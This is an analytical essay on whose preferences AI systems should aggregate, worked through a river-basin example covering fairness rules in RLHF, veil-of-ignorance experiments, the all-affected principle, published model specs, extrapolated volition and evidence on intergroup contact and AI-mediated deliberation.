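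There is some evidence that AI agents can find better deals than people do. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three, with access to an AI adviser, coach or delegate. They liked the adviser best (44%) and the delegate much less (19%), but their total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in every condition, but people often changed or ignored those proposals when they made the final decision.

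Some people will have better agents than others. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that people with weaker agents predictably lose out, and discusses proposals to give everyone a basic service or to match agents with others of similar ability. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) adds that some agents will represent groups and organisations, so unequal resources for agents could lead to unequal outcomes for people. Even with equally good agents, the Southerners would still have to pay the North 70 if the North had the right to dig.

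### Tests in AI training

Researchers have started to train language models with some of these rules. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is least satisfied. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority significantly worse as the minority's share of the data shrank. A likely reason is that a reward model can't learn much about a group from a few examples. Giving the South priority doesn't help if the reward model misrepresents what the South wants.

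*APPA* (2026) compared training models on the average of groups' scores, on the minimum, and on an adaptive combination. Training on the minimum usually treated the groups evenly, but the worst-served group still scored lower than under the adaptive rule. So maximin can fail to maximize the lowest score when used to train a model. On one set of questions about global opinions, the adaptive rule raised the worst-served group's score from about 0.66–0.72 in the original models to 0.81–0.84.

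Other results are encouraging but narrow. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that learning separate rewards for people with different preferences narrowed the gaps between groups. *GTAlign* (2025) found that a reward based on a product did better than one based on a sum. But its two parties were the user and the model, a poor stand-in for two communities that want the same water.

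Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a different protection, a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. They used the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, and counted people as harmed if they did worse than they would have with the model picking answers at random. Maximising total welfare harmed some people, as did standard training and the lottery. The floor prevented this by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, and protecting a small number of people caused most of that fall. The same choice arises with the reservoir, which a floor of 10 units would block and a floor of 9 would allow.

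*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training models on bridging scores. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note, and the writing model would learn to produce notes that appeal to users who usually disagree. A survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), finds that rules based on welfare or bargaining can make one group less dominant, but that the results depend strongly on which measure of welfare the designer picks.

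### A plan that every voter likes

Suppose a pumping scheme would take water from the lake. Each of the 100 voters would gain 1 unit, and each of the 50 people who fish there, who have no vote, would lose 4. The voters would gain 100 in total and the fishers would lose 200, for a net loss of 100.

A Northerner values the scheme at 60 + 40λ − 200λ and supports it if λ is below 3/8. A Southerner values it at 40 + 60λ − 200λ and supports it if λ is below 2/7, or about 0.29. So when λ is below 2/7, every voter favours the scheme, and any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle must approve it.

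Every rule in the table would choose the scheme if it counted only the voters, since the minimum rises from 10 to 11 and the Nash product from 100 to 121. The scheme wins every vote and has full approval in both groups, so a bridging system would rate it highly as common ground. AI agents representing the two groups would have no disagreement to negotiate. The fishers would be protected only if the voters cared enough about them, as they would at a λ of 0.6.

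A designer could forbid the scheme anyway, but this would break the Pareto principle. Kaplow and Shavell, who want to count every preference, reject principles of fairness because of such conflicts. They argue that any principle that considers something other than people's own utility will sometimes make everyone worse off. This objection is strong when everyone affected is worse off, but forbidding the pumping would make 100 voters slightly worse off and 50 fishers much better off.

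Amartya Sen showed that liberty can conflict with unanimity even when nobody is left out. He imagined a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude had to. If each man decides what he reads, the lewd man reads the book. But both would prefer the prude to read it, so the Pareto principle requires that instead. Sen concluded that society shouldn't always follow the principle, because a unanimous preference can come from two people wanting to meddle in each other's lives.

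Chang defends the philosopher Allan Gibbard's solution, which lets people waive their rights. If both men want the prude to read the book, they can agree that he will. Sen objected that the lewd man couldn't make sure the prude read it, and that meddling would always override personal rights. Chang replies that a deal can be worth having even if it is hard to enforce. He argues that a meddling preference overrides a right only when the person giving up the right cares more about meddling than about the right. If either man refuses on principle, the preference is no longer unanimous and the conflict disappears.

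This seems a good answer for the two readers, because they are the only people affected and each can give up a right of their own. It doesn't help the towns, because they can't waive the fishers' claim to the lake. If the fishers' preferences counted, support for the scheme wouldn't be unanimous, so the Pareto principle would no longer require it. But a vote alone might not protect the fishers, who could lose by 100 to 50, which is exactly two-thirds. The scheme would fail under maximin, because the fishers would drop from 10 units to 6, and under the Nash product, which would fall from 1,000 to 11 × 11 × 6 = 726.

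## Can impartiality be imposed, and towards whom?

The pumping scheme passes every rule that counts only the voters. To stop it, a designer needs a limit that doesn't depend on what the voters want. She could ask people to choose rules without knowing which side they will be on, require that a decision stay the same when people trade places, or set a minimum that nobody may fall below. Any of these can protect the Southerners, but none protects the fishers unless somebody first decides to include them.

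### Choosing without knowing your place

In Harsanyi's test, people imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the society, which makes a selfish choice impartial. A Northerner who cares only about herself has to consider both regions because she could end up in either, so her λ doesn't need to change. Harsanyi called someone in this position an impartial observer. Her expected benefit is the average benefit across the society, so she picks the option with the highest average. The reservoir gives each Northerner 5 and takes 1 from each Southerner. With a 60% chance of being a Northerner and a 40% chance of being a Southerner, she gains 2.6 on average, so she approves it.

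The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind the veil don't know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, wealth or abilities. Rawls also assumed that they don't know the odds of being in any given position, so they can't tell how many people are Northerners or work out an average. They are also choosing for a whole lifetime. Rawls thought they would follow the maximin rule, which is to make the worst position as good as possible. Under that rule, they would reject the reservoir.

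Rawls wanted principles for a society's main institutions, not a maximin rule to apply to one reservoir at a time. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out the two he arrived at. The first gives everyone an equal right to the same basic liberties. The second requires that social and economic inequalities be attached to positions open to all under fair conditions, and that they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Philosophers disagree about whether private companies count among these institutions, so it isn't clear that the principles apply to a company's chatbot.

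Harsanyi and Rawls each had a good example against the other's view. Suppose a project would give 99 people 1 unit each and take from the hundredth person all 10 units she has. Harsanyi's observer would accept it because the average gain is 0.89 units. Rawls objected that this treats a society like one person who accepts a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, although the person who loses here never gets the gain. Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article with the example of a person who has a dull job in New York and is offered a better one in Chicago. Under Rawls's maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, she would turn the offer down because the plane might crash.

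A veil can also hide too little. If a Northerner knows that she is from the North but not which farm is hers, she will still approve the canal. In real life people know both. The closest practical substitute for a veil is to agree on rules before anyone knows where the next project will go. This could work among towns that are sometimes upstream of a project and sometimes downstream, but the Northerners in the basin are always upstream.

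### The veil in an experiment

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the veil of ignorance on people choosing instructions for an AI assistant. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some with many more trees than others. The other three members were bots that the researchers passed off as people. The participant could have the assistant help with the harvest by collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working in the richer fields, or by collecting trees for the players who started out worst off. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others found out only afterwards. They all expected a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest.

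Across five studies, the researchers recruited 2,508 people online and analysed the choices of 2,101. In the two largest studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil. If half of the people who knew their field chose this, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The first study found an odds ratio of 9.3, but the study was small, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

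After the harvest, participants drew a new field and said what they would choose next time. In the second study, among participants whose earlier choice would now cost them money, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil stuck with that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Most of those who had chosen the largest harvest abandoned it, whether they had chosen from behind the veil (29% stuck with it) or knowing their field (33%).

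Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and even less for political views. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and people who have just helped the worst-off are likely to describe their choice as fair.

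Two of the smaller studies make the result harder to interpret. In one, participants knew that the other players were bots, and the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off, even though nobody needed help. In the other, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two instructions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no significant effect. So the word "disadvantaged" may explain part of the veil's effect, though a study of 235 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

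The experiment also doesn't settle whether Rawls or Harsanyi was right. Participants drew one of four fields at random, which is closer to Harsanyi's version, and most of those behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. That choice fits Rawls's theory, but it may also fit Harsanyi's. His observer maximises benefit rather than the number of trees, so she might also send the assistant to the poorest field if an extra tree is worth more to someone who has few. In 2019 Huang, Greene and Bazerman found that veil reasoning made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, which is what Harsanyi would expect.

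There doesn't seem to be an independent replication with human participants. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) used a veil to study judgements about self-driving cars, but its design was different and revealed personal information in stages. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated an older veil experiment with AI agents instead of people, and found that the agents' judgements could differ from people's and depended on the model and the language. A developer would therefore be taking a risk by replacing a human panel with a simulated one.

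The experiment also had no in-group or out-group. The four players had different fields but no history or loyalties, and the assistant's choice affected nobody else. One could add a fifth field whose owner loses trees whenever the assistant helps the other four, and leave that field out of the draw. Participants behind the veil would then know they could never be assigned the fifth field.

### Swapping the names

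Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if swapping voters' names doesn't change the result. Majority rule is anonymous, because if a Northerner and a Southerner exchange ballots, the canal still gets 60 votes. Adding up all-things-considered preferences is anonymous too. Yet both rules select the canal when λ is 0, because they treat ballots equally and voters have already left the other side's interests out of their ballots.

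A stricter version swaps outcomes between people. Suppose a second canal has the same gains and losses as the first, but the winners are the 40 Southerners and 20 of the Northerners, and the losers are the other 40 Northerners. A rule that ignores who people are should give the same verdict on both canals, but neither method does when λ is 0.

| Rule | Original canal | Canal with the places swapped |
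|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, λ = 0 | Accepts, 60 to 40 | Rejects, 40 to 60 |
| Sum of all-things-considered preferences, λ = 0 | Accepts (+400) | Rejects (−2,000) |
| Sum of everyone's own benefits | Rejects (−20) | Rejects (−20) |
| Maximin | Rejects (lowest falls to 8) | Rejects (lowest falls to 8) |

This test is useful for an AI system because a developer can run it without knowing anyone's λ. She describes the same project twice, with the groups reversed the second time, and checks whether the answer changes. Bladon and Bent did something similar when they swapped two countries' roles in a dispute.

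A bad rule can pass the test, such as one that always favours whoever is already best off. The test also excludes some rules that people find attractive. Multiplying the groups' average benefits gives a Southerner more influence than a Northerner, because her gain has a weight of one fortieth in her group's average, while a Northerner's has a weight of one sixtieth. Anyone who thinks a permanent minority deserves that extra protection, or that the North should get more water because it paid for the dam, has to give up strict anonymity.

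### A floor under everyone

A right can protect people even when violating it would increase the total. Rawls's basic liberties work this way, since he thought no economic gain could justify taking them away. In the basin, everyone might have a right to drinking water and to a warning before the gates open.

A floor of 9 units would allow the reservoir but block the canal, which leaves each Southerner with 8. In veil experiments that Weidinger and colleagues review, Frohlich and colleagues found support for combining a floor with a high total. This is a sensible compromise between Rawls and Harsanyi, and it is probably closer than either theory to what most governments try to do.

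The assistant can apply a floor without knowing what anyone wants, so the floor can cover people who never vote. The pumping scheme would leave each fisher with 6 units. A floor of 9 that covered the fishers would block the scheme even if all 100 voters favoured it, which would violate the Pareto principle.

However, somebody has to decide where the floor goes. A floor of 8 units would permit the canal. A floor also doesn't protect people from losses that don't take them below it. A floor of 9 would let the North take 1 unit from each Southerner to give each Northerner a tenth of a unit. In a severe drought there might not be enough water to keep everyone at 9, and the assistant couldn't use the floor to decide who should go short.

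### A veil around the group

In his 2002 article *Open and Closed Impartiality*, Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of being impartial. Closed impartiality treats the members of a group equally and consults only them. Open impartiality also consults people outside the group. Sen classed Rawls's veil of ignorance as closed, because the people behind it choose for their own society.

People behind a closed veil can be fair to everyone inside it while λ stays at 0 for everyone outside, as the pumping scheme shows. If the veil covers only the 100 voters, each is certain to gain 1, so they approve the scheme. If it also covers the 50 fishers, each person has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 4. That is an average loss of about 0.67, so Harsanyi's observer would reject the scheme, as would anyone applying Rawls's maximin rule. People behind a veil that covers only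 the North would approve the canal for the same reason the town voters approve the pumping.

Rawls addressed foreigners in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he imagined a second agreement, among representatives of different peoples, that includes a duty to help societies in severe difficulty. But the fishing families might not count as a people, and their representatives would join after the towns had settled the rules among themselves.

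Sen's second reason for consulting outsiders applies even when a decision affects only members, who may share a prejudice that none of them notices. He took this idea from Adam Smith, who asked how our conduct would look to a spectator at some distance. Smith's example was the killing of newborns in ancient Greece, which even Plato and Aristotle accepted because it was customary.

An outside judge, like a referee from another town, can be useful even if she cares little about the people involved, as long as she cares about each of them equally. Suppose she comes from another river basin and gives everyone in this one a weight of λ. The canal is worth 60λ − 80λ = −20λ to her, and the pumping scheme is worth 100λ − 200λ = −100λ. She therefore opposes both at any λ above 0, even 0.01.

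Relying on an outside judge stops working if she likes one side better. A judge who shares the Northerners' religion and counts them at 0.8 and the Southerners at 0.5 values the canal at 48 − 40 = +8 and approves it. Outsiders may also know less about the river and don't have to live with the result. Sen wanted their views to inform the discussion but did not propose giving them a vote.

### Everyone the decision affects

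A more direct way to include the fishers is to hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle, and Conitzer and colleagues start from it as an ideal.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin found that the principle is circular. Who should vote depends on whom the decision affects, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Suppose the towns must choose between the pumping scheme, which would lower the lake, and a well that would leave it alone. If they choose the well, the fishers are unaffected and the towns were right not to give them a vote, but if they choose to pump, the fishers should have had one.

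If we include everyone whom the options on the agenda might affect, whoever writes the agenda can leave people out by choosing the options. If we instead include everyone whom any possible agenda might affect, we include more or less the whole world. Goodin followed the argument this far, to a vote for nearly everyone on nearly everything. As a fallback, he considered limiting what a group may do to people who have no vote in it.

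A worldwide vote on sluice gates would be absurd. It would be expensive, and the Southerners would be 40 voters among billions who had never heard of the river. Weighting votes by people's stakes would fix the second problem, but someone would have to estimate the stakes.

"Affected" also needs a definition. If being upset counts, a man in another country who hates Southerners can demand a vote on their well. The principle makes more sense if it covers only what happens to people themselves, which again requires Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences. Even a designer who won't filter out external preferences may therefore need the distinction to decide whose preferences to collect.

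Designers have to answer these questions before they aggregate anyone's values, because a vote can't settle who gets to vote. Seth Baum argues that they can't leave the questions to the AI either, because an AI that asks people who should count has already chosen whom to ask.

Baum also considers whether to exclude people with violent or antisocial values. Somebody would have to decide which values qualify, and ideas about madness, for example, have changed enormously over the centuries. In the basin, Harsanyi's filter would be safer because it would discard a hostile Northerner's malice but still count his interest in his harvest. Excluding him would punish him for an opinion by letting his fields dry up.

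### Speaking for people who can't take part

Some of the people and animals a system affects can't answer its questions. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Future generations can't answer either, and some philosophers would give standing to animals and perhaps to advanced AI systems. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals.

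How well a representative, or proxy, serves a group depends on who holds the job. Suppose the towns give the fishers 50 votes but appoint 50 Northerners to cast them. If λ is below 2/7 and the proxies vote their own preferences, the pumping scheme passes by 150 votes to 0, and the fishers appear to have agreed to it. They would have been better off with no proxies, because they could at least have objected that nobody consulted them.

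Unlike the fishers, a child or an unborn farmer can't choose a proxy. Someone who already has standing must choose for them, which raises the original question again. New Zealand tried sharing such a choice in a 2017 law that made the Whanganui River a legal person with two human representatives, one nominated by the government and the other by Māori tribes with interests in the river. Neither side can choose both representatives, but this arrangement does less to protect anyone whom both sides would like to ignore.

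A further difficulty is that future people would outvote everyone alive if each had a proxy with one vote. Baum points out that AI systems with standing could do the same, because anyone could copy them. Refusing AI systems standing would avoid this, but if they deserved it, the refusal would resemble a minority government disenfranchising the majority. A floor is easier to extend to such groups than a vote. The towns can promise to leave enough water in the lake for the next century without estimating how many people will fish there.

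### What developers have written

AI companies already make some of these choices in public. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, though they have little independent guidance on how to write them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls Claude's a constitution.

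OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the Spec would now rest on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". Both seem to cover a fishing family that never uses the product.

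The Spec also sets minimum protections. The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier listed preventing serious harm to "users or others" among its goals and set red lines to protect human safety and human rights. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged.

Mowshowitz was less happy with two other changes. OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity, which it described as part of retiring style guidance. It also moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz reports an AI model's opinion that this second change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. But it could matter to the fishers, because harm to the lake is a side effect of irrigating fields, and the upstream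 towns might be the user.

OpenAI explained in March 2026 why it doesn't tell its models to do what is best for everyone. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

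Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, similarly separates people who give instructions from people who don't. As The Decoder explains, Claude's "principals" are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Other people have no authority to instruct Claude, but Anthropic asks it to consider their interests. If Claude negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. On pluralism, Anthropic asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions would have reason to welcome, and mentions the veil of ignorance as one helpful approach. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rigid rules, but its "hard constraints" rule out a few kinds of high-stakes behaviour entirely.

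This division of roles is defensible for the same reason that Ana's father may hire a lawyer. But the hardest part of the river case remains open, because both documents require a model to consider outsiders and neither specifies how much an outsider's loss should count against a user's gain. A model that "attends to" the Southerners with a λ of 0.7 would still help the North build the canal, while one with a λ of 0.8 would object. The absolute limits are meant for extreme cases such as mass violence, and a canal that leaves each Southerner 2 units worse off is far less severe.

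The two documents also leave open who is behind the veil and whose welcome counts when traditions disagree about the river. Some vagueness is sensible in a text that has to cover so many subjects, and a fixed λ of 0.75 would be silly. But training still gives the model some weight, and nobody has measured it for this model or for other deployed systems.

### A rule that nobody voted for

A Northerner might accept all of this as moral philosophy and still ask what right a software company, or a river assistant's designer, has to impose it. The towns installed the assistant, but they never voted for a floor or for the fishers' standing. Weidinger and colleagues also think developers shouldn't encode values just because they hold them, and they see the veil partly as a way to avoid doing so.

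The usual reply is that every vote needs a rule about who can vote, and no vote can have approved the first such rule. The towns never voted to exclude the fishers either. The 1,000 Americans who helped write principles for Anthropic's chatbot could vote on the principles, but not on whether the panel should be American. A designer who adopts the towns' electorate imposes a boundary, as does one who widens it. Baum concludes that collecting people's values can reduce how much designers impose their own, but can't stop them from imposing some.

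This answers the claim that leaving the fishers out is neutral, but it doesn't show that every constraint is equally legitimate. A designer has to decide who votes but doesn't have to decide that nobody may fall below 9 units, and could use "someone has to decide" to justify almost anything. The more a constraint settles in advance, the stronger the justification it needs, so a detailed plan for dividing the water needs far more than a rule against poisoning the people downstream, which needs very little.

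Imposing the rule and then asking people whether they want to keep it might earn it legitimacy afterwards. The people in the harvest experiment who stuck with a choice that had begun to cost them money give some reason for optimism. But the answer, as in the first vote, depends on who gets asked. Suppose the designer gives the fishers standing and a year later asks all 150 people whether the fishers should keep it. If removing their standing would let the pumping go ahead, and the towns' λ is still below 2/7, the fishers lose by 100 votes to 50.

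## Would reflection or contact widen people's concern?

If λ in the towns rose above 3/8, every voter would oppose the pumping scheme, and the fishers would be safe without a floor or a vote. Above 0.75, the Northerners would stop wanting the canal too. Some proposals therefore try to change people's preferences before aggregating them. An AI system could estimate what people would want after long reflection, help them talk to outsiders, or argue with them.

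### Counting what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wished they were. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, a helpful AI would conclude that Fred really wants box B.

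Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, and Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out. Harsanyi's filter would discard this wish because it is malicious, whereas Yudkowsky's method discards it because Fred himself would reject it if he hated less.

The proposal covers everyone alive, so the fishers would count. A strong, settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Both rules would help the Southerners oppose the canal, but Yudkowsky had second thoughts before he finished the essay and demoted the rules to features that people might choose later.

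He expected reflection to bring people's wishes closer together, partly because hatreds cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast may hate each other, but the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce each other. Hatreds don't fully cancel when the groups differ in size. If everyone in the basin has a λ of −0.5, a Northerner still gets a total weight of 40 and a Southerner only 10. Loyalty is a bigger problem, because the wishes of 60 Northerners who love the North and ignore the South also reinforce each other.

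Reflection has to make people care about more people, and Yudkowsky wasn't sure it would. He guessed that most people want to be kinder than they are, but called his evidence for this worthless. If only 20% of people turned out to be kind on reflection, he saw "a real possibility" that the other 80% would vote to disenfranchise them. He still refused to include a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong and thought that programmers who fixed the outcome would be taking over the world. As a safeguard, he proposed a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted result and stop the project but could not edit the result.

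Reflection might instead make loyalty more consistent. Suppose a Northerner believes her town has a duty to keep its water for its own children, but feels some sympathy for the South and has a λ of 0.3. After a year's thought, she might decide the belief was a prejudice or the sympathy was a weakness. If she wishes she were more loyal, a method that makes her more like the person she wishes she were could reduce her λ to 0. In the 60-country survey, asking people what was morally right barely changed how they divided money, though a moment's thought in a telephone interview is weak evidence of what years of reflection would do.

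Readers of a blog post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, disagreed about this. One thought that people with time to reflect and learn would give up their most destructive aims. Another asked whether the proposal was about altruism or bargaining. If it is a bargain, the AI must not make anyone who can shut it down worse off, whatever that person's values. That would protect a hostile Northerner who could shut it down, but not the fishers.

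### Meeting the other side

Nobody can run Yudkowsky's procedure, but researchers have studied whether people come to care more about outsiders after meeting them. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice if the groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the authorities' support. In *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduced prejudice, and that the improvement usually extended to the whole out-group.

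Most of those studies didn't assign people to contact at random, so friendlier people may have met more outsiders to begin with. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) describes how the estimated effect shrank as the evidence improved. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Its last column covers only studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave disappointing results unreported.

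| Review | Studies | Average effect | Registered studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) | 515 studies, few of them experiments | 0.43 | Not reported |
| Paluck and colleagues (2019) | 27 experiments | 0.39 | 0.02 (3 studies) |
| Clochard (2024) | 44 papers | 0.22 | 0.13 (13 studies) |
| Lowe (2025) | 41 experiments | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Lowe's figure is for contact alone. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13.

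Whether the effect of contact is 0.43 or 0.08 could change the result of the canal vote. Suppose the Northerners' λ follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 6 of the 60 would oppose the canal, and it would pass by 54 votes to 46. If contact raised everyone's λ by 0.43 standard deviations, about 12 would oppose it and it would lose by 52 to 48. With an effect of 0.08, only about 7 would oppose it, and it would still pass. These figures may overstate the effect of contact, since most of the studies measured attitudes or friendships, which may change more easily than a vote about water.

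People also tend to warm to the individuals they meet more than to the rest of their group. In an experiment in Iraq that Lowe describes, Christian footballers joined either all-Christian teams or teams that included Muslims. Six months after the programme ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But the researchers could not detect any difference in how likely they were to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or donate to a mixed charity. A Northerner might similarly make friends with a Southern teammate and still vote to take the South's water.

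Even long contact under good conditions can achieve little. In Norway, soldiers who shared rooms with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Male soldiers who lived with women became more egalitarian, but the effect had disappeared six months later. In Hungarian schools, seating pupils beside classmates of another ethnicity for several hundred hours had no detectable effect on discrimination or friendships.

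The benefits of short programmes also often fade. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* found benefits that didn't last a month. *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* found an improvement in attitudes to LGBT people that disappeared within a week. That paper also cites a review in which only 8 of 28 experiments on face-to-face contact measured results at least a day later. *Building Social Cohesion Through Intergroup Contact* found no direct improvement in group relations from a large British youth programme, although an earlier study of the programme had found a small improvement after four to six months.

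Surveys that follow people over time offer weaker evidence that contact improves attitudes than they once seemed to. In *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact*, Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 31 datasets covering 33,348 people. They found that contact appeared to improve later attitudes under the usual statistical method, but not under two methods that take more account of lasting differences between people. Someone with authoritarian views, for example, may both avoid outsiders and dislike them for years, which can make it look as though avoiding them caused the dislike.

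Contact can also make relations worse, and Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programmes would do so. Lebanese and Syrian teenagers who took classes together became less prejudiced, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. At a mixed youth camp in India, boys who had more contact with the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger from it. The larger or more powerful group drove both results, which is a problem for a remedy that depends on changing the Northerners.

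Contact may change the smaller group in a way that hurts it. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) describes growing evidence that contact reduces disadvantaged groups' support for social change. Southerners with Northern friends might find it harder to campaign against the canal.

Online contact had the largest effects, about 0.25 standard deviations larger than those of meeting in person. Most of these experiments had supporters of opposing political parties exchange text messages. The effects may be larger because people find texting less stressful than meeting, or because they are more inclined to give the answers researchers seem to want. If the effect is real, an AI system could produce it cheaply by arranging such conversations.

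### Feeling part of humanity

Some people already identify with more than their nation. In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied about 11,000 people in the United States, China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. They sorted participants into groups with high, medium and low "global consciousness" using questions about identifying with all humanity, openness to other cultures and concern for people elsewhere.

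In a prisoner's dilemma with real money, participants high in global consciousness gave 58.7% of their money to compatriots and 56.0% to foreigners. Those low in global consciousness gave 50.8% and 44.8%. The gap was 2.7 points in the high group and 6.0 in the low group, but global consciousness explained less than 1% of the variation in favouritism. When the researchers measured global consciousness about three months before the game, it no longer predicted how much people gave to either partner, though the high group still favoured compatriots less than the low group did. So many participants had dropped out before the game that a small effect would have been hard to find.

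These results don't show that teaching people to feel like citizens of the world would make them more generous to foreigners. About 80% of participants stayed in the same category over eight months, so the trait may be hard to change. Liu, Choi and colleagues think people can cultivate it over a lifetime, but a decision about a canal has to be made sooner than that.

### Has moral concern grown through history?

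Concern may widen much more over centuries than it does in an eight-week experiment. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that people first cared about their family or tribe, then their nation, then humanity, and are starting to include animals. He attributed much of this change to reasoning. Yudkowsky likewise points out that most Americans of 1800, including many opponents of slavery, would have been appalled by marriages between black and white people.

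Critics reply that concern has shrunk in some directions. Many societies once had strong duties to ancestors and gods, and some protected sacred animals that people now farm. People also say they care more about animals, but it isn't clear that they treat farmed animals better. Whether moral concern has widened overall depends partly on who deserves it; for example, someone who thinks the dead have no interests won't count neglecting ancestors as a loss.

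Even if concern has grown, reflection may not be the cause. Excluded groups fought for their rights, and people in richer, safer societies may find it easier to sympathise with strangers. Institutions may also matter, given the tentative link between living under democracy and treating strangers more equally. If women's suffrage owed more to campaigning than to men's private reflection, an AI that predicted only what men would think after more reflection could fail to predict the change. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by having people "grow up" together in the extrapolation, so that they can argue with and influence one another, but the AI would then have to predict who would win.

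### An AI in the middle

AI systems can already help real people deliberate. In the best-known experiment, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). In groups of up to five, participants each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements and picked one by predicting how the participants would vote. Participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it in response.

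According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups that used the AI ended up less divided, but groups that talked without a mediator did not. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. This extra weight would help the Southerners if they took part.

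Finding common ground would do little for the fishers unless the towns came to care more about them, because towns that cared little could still agree on the pumping scheme. Participants in the study by Tessler, Evans and colleagues never spoke to one another directly. The researchers note that this makes it easier to be candid, but may prevent the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet face to face.

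Adding fishers to the discussion would be the obvious improvement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe public consultations on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, where everyone affected was encouraged to take part. The new rules weighed ten factors and won wide praise, but took 20 years to complete. An AI mediator could include many more people much sooner. The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables' statements in stages. They also warn that statements written to please a very large group may become short and bland. For example, people who want to protect the lake and people who plan to drain it might both endorse "We value the lake."

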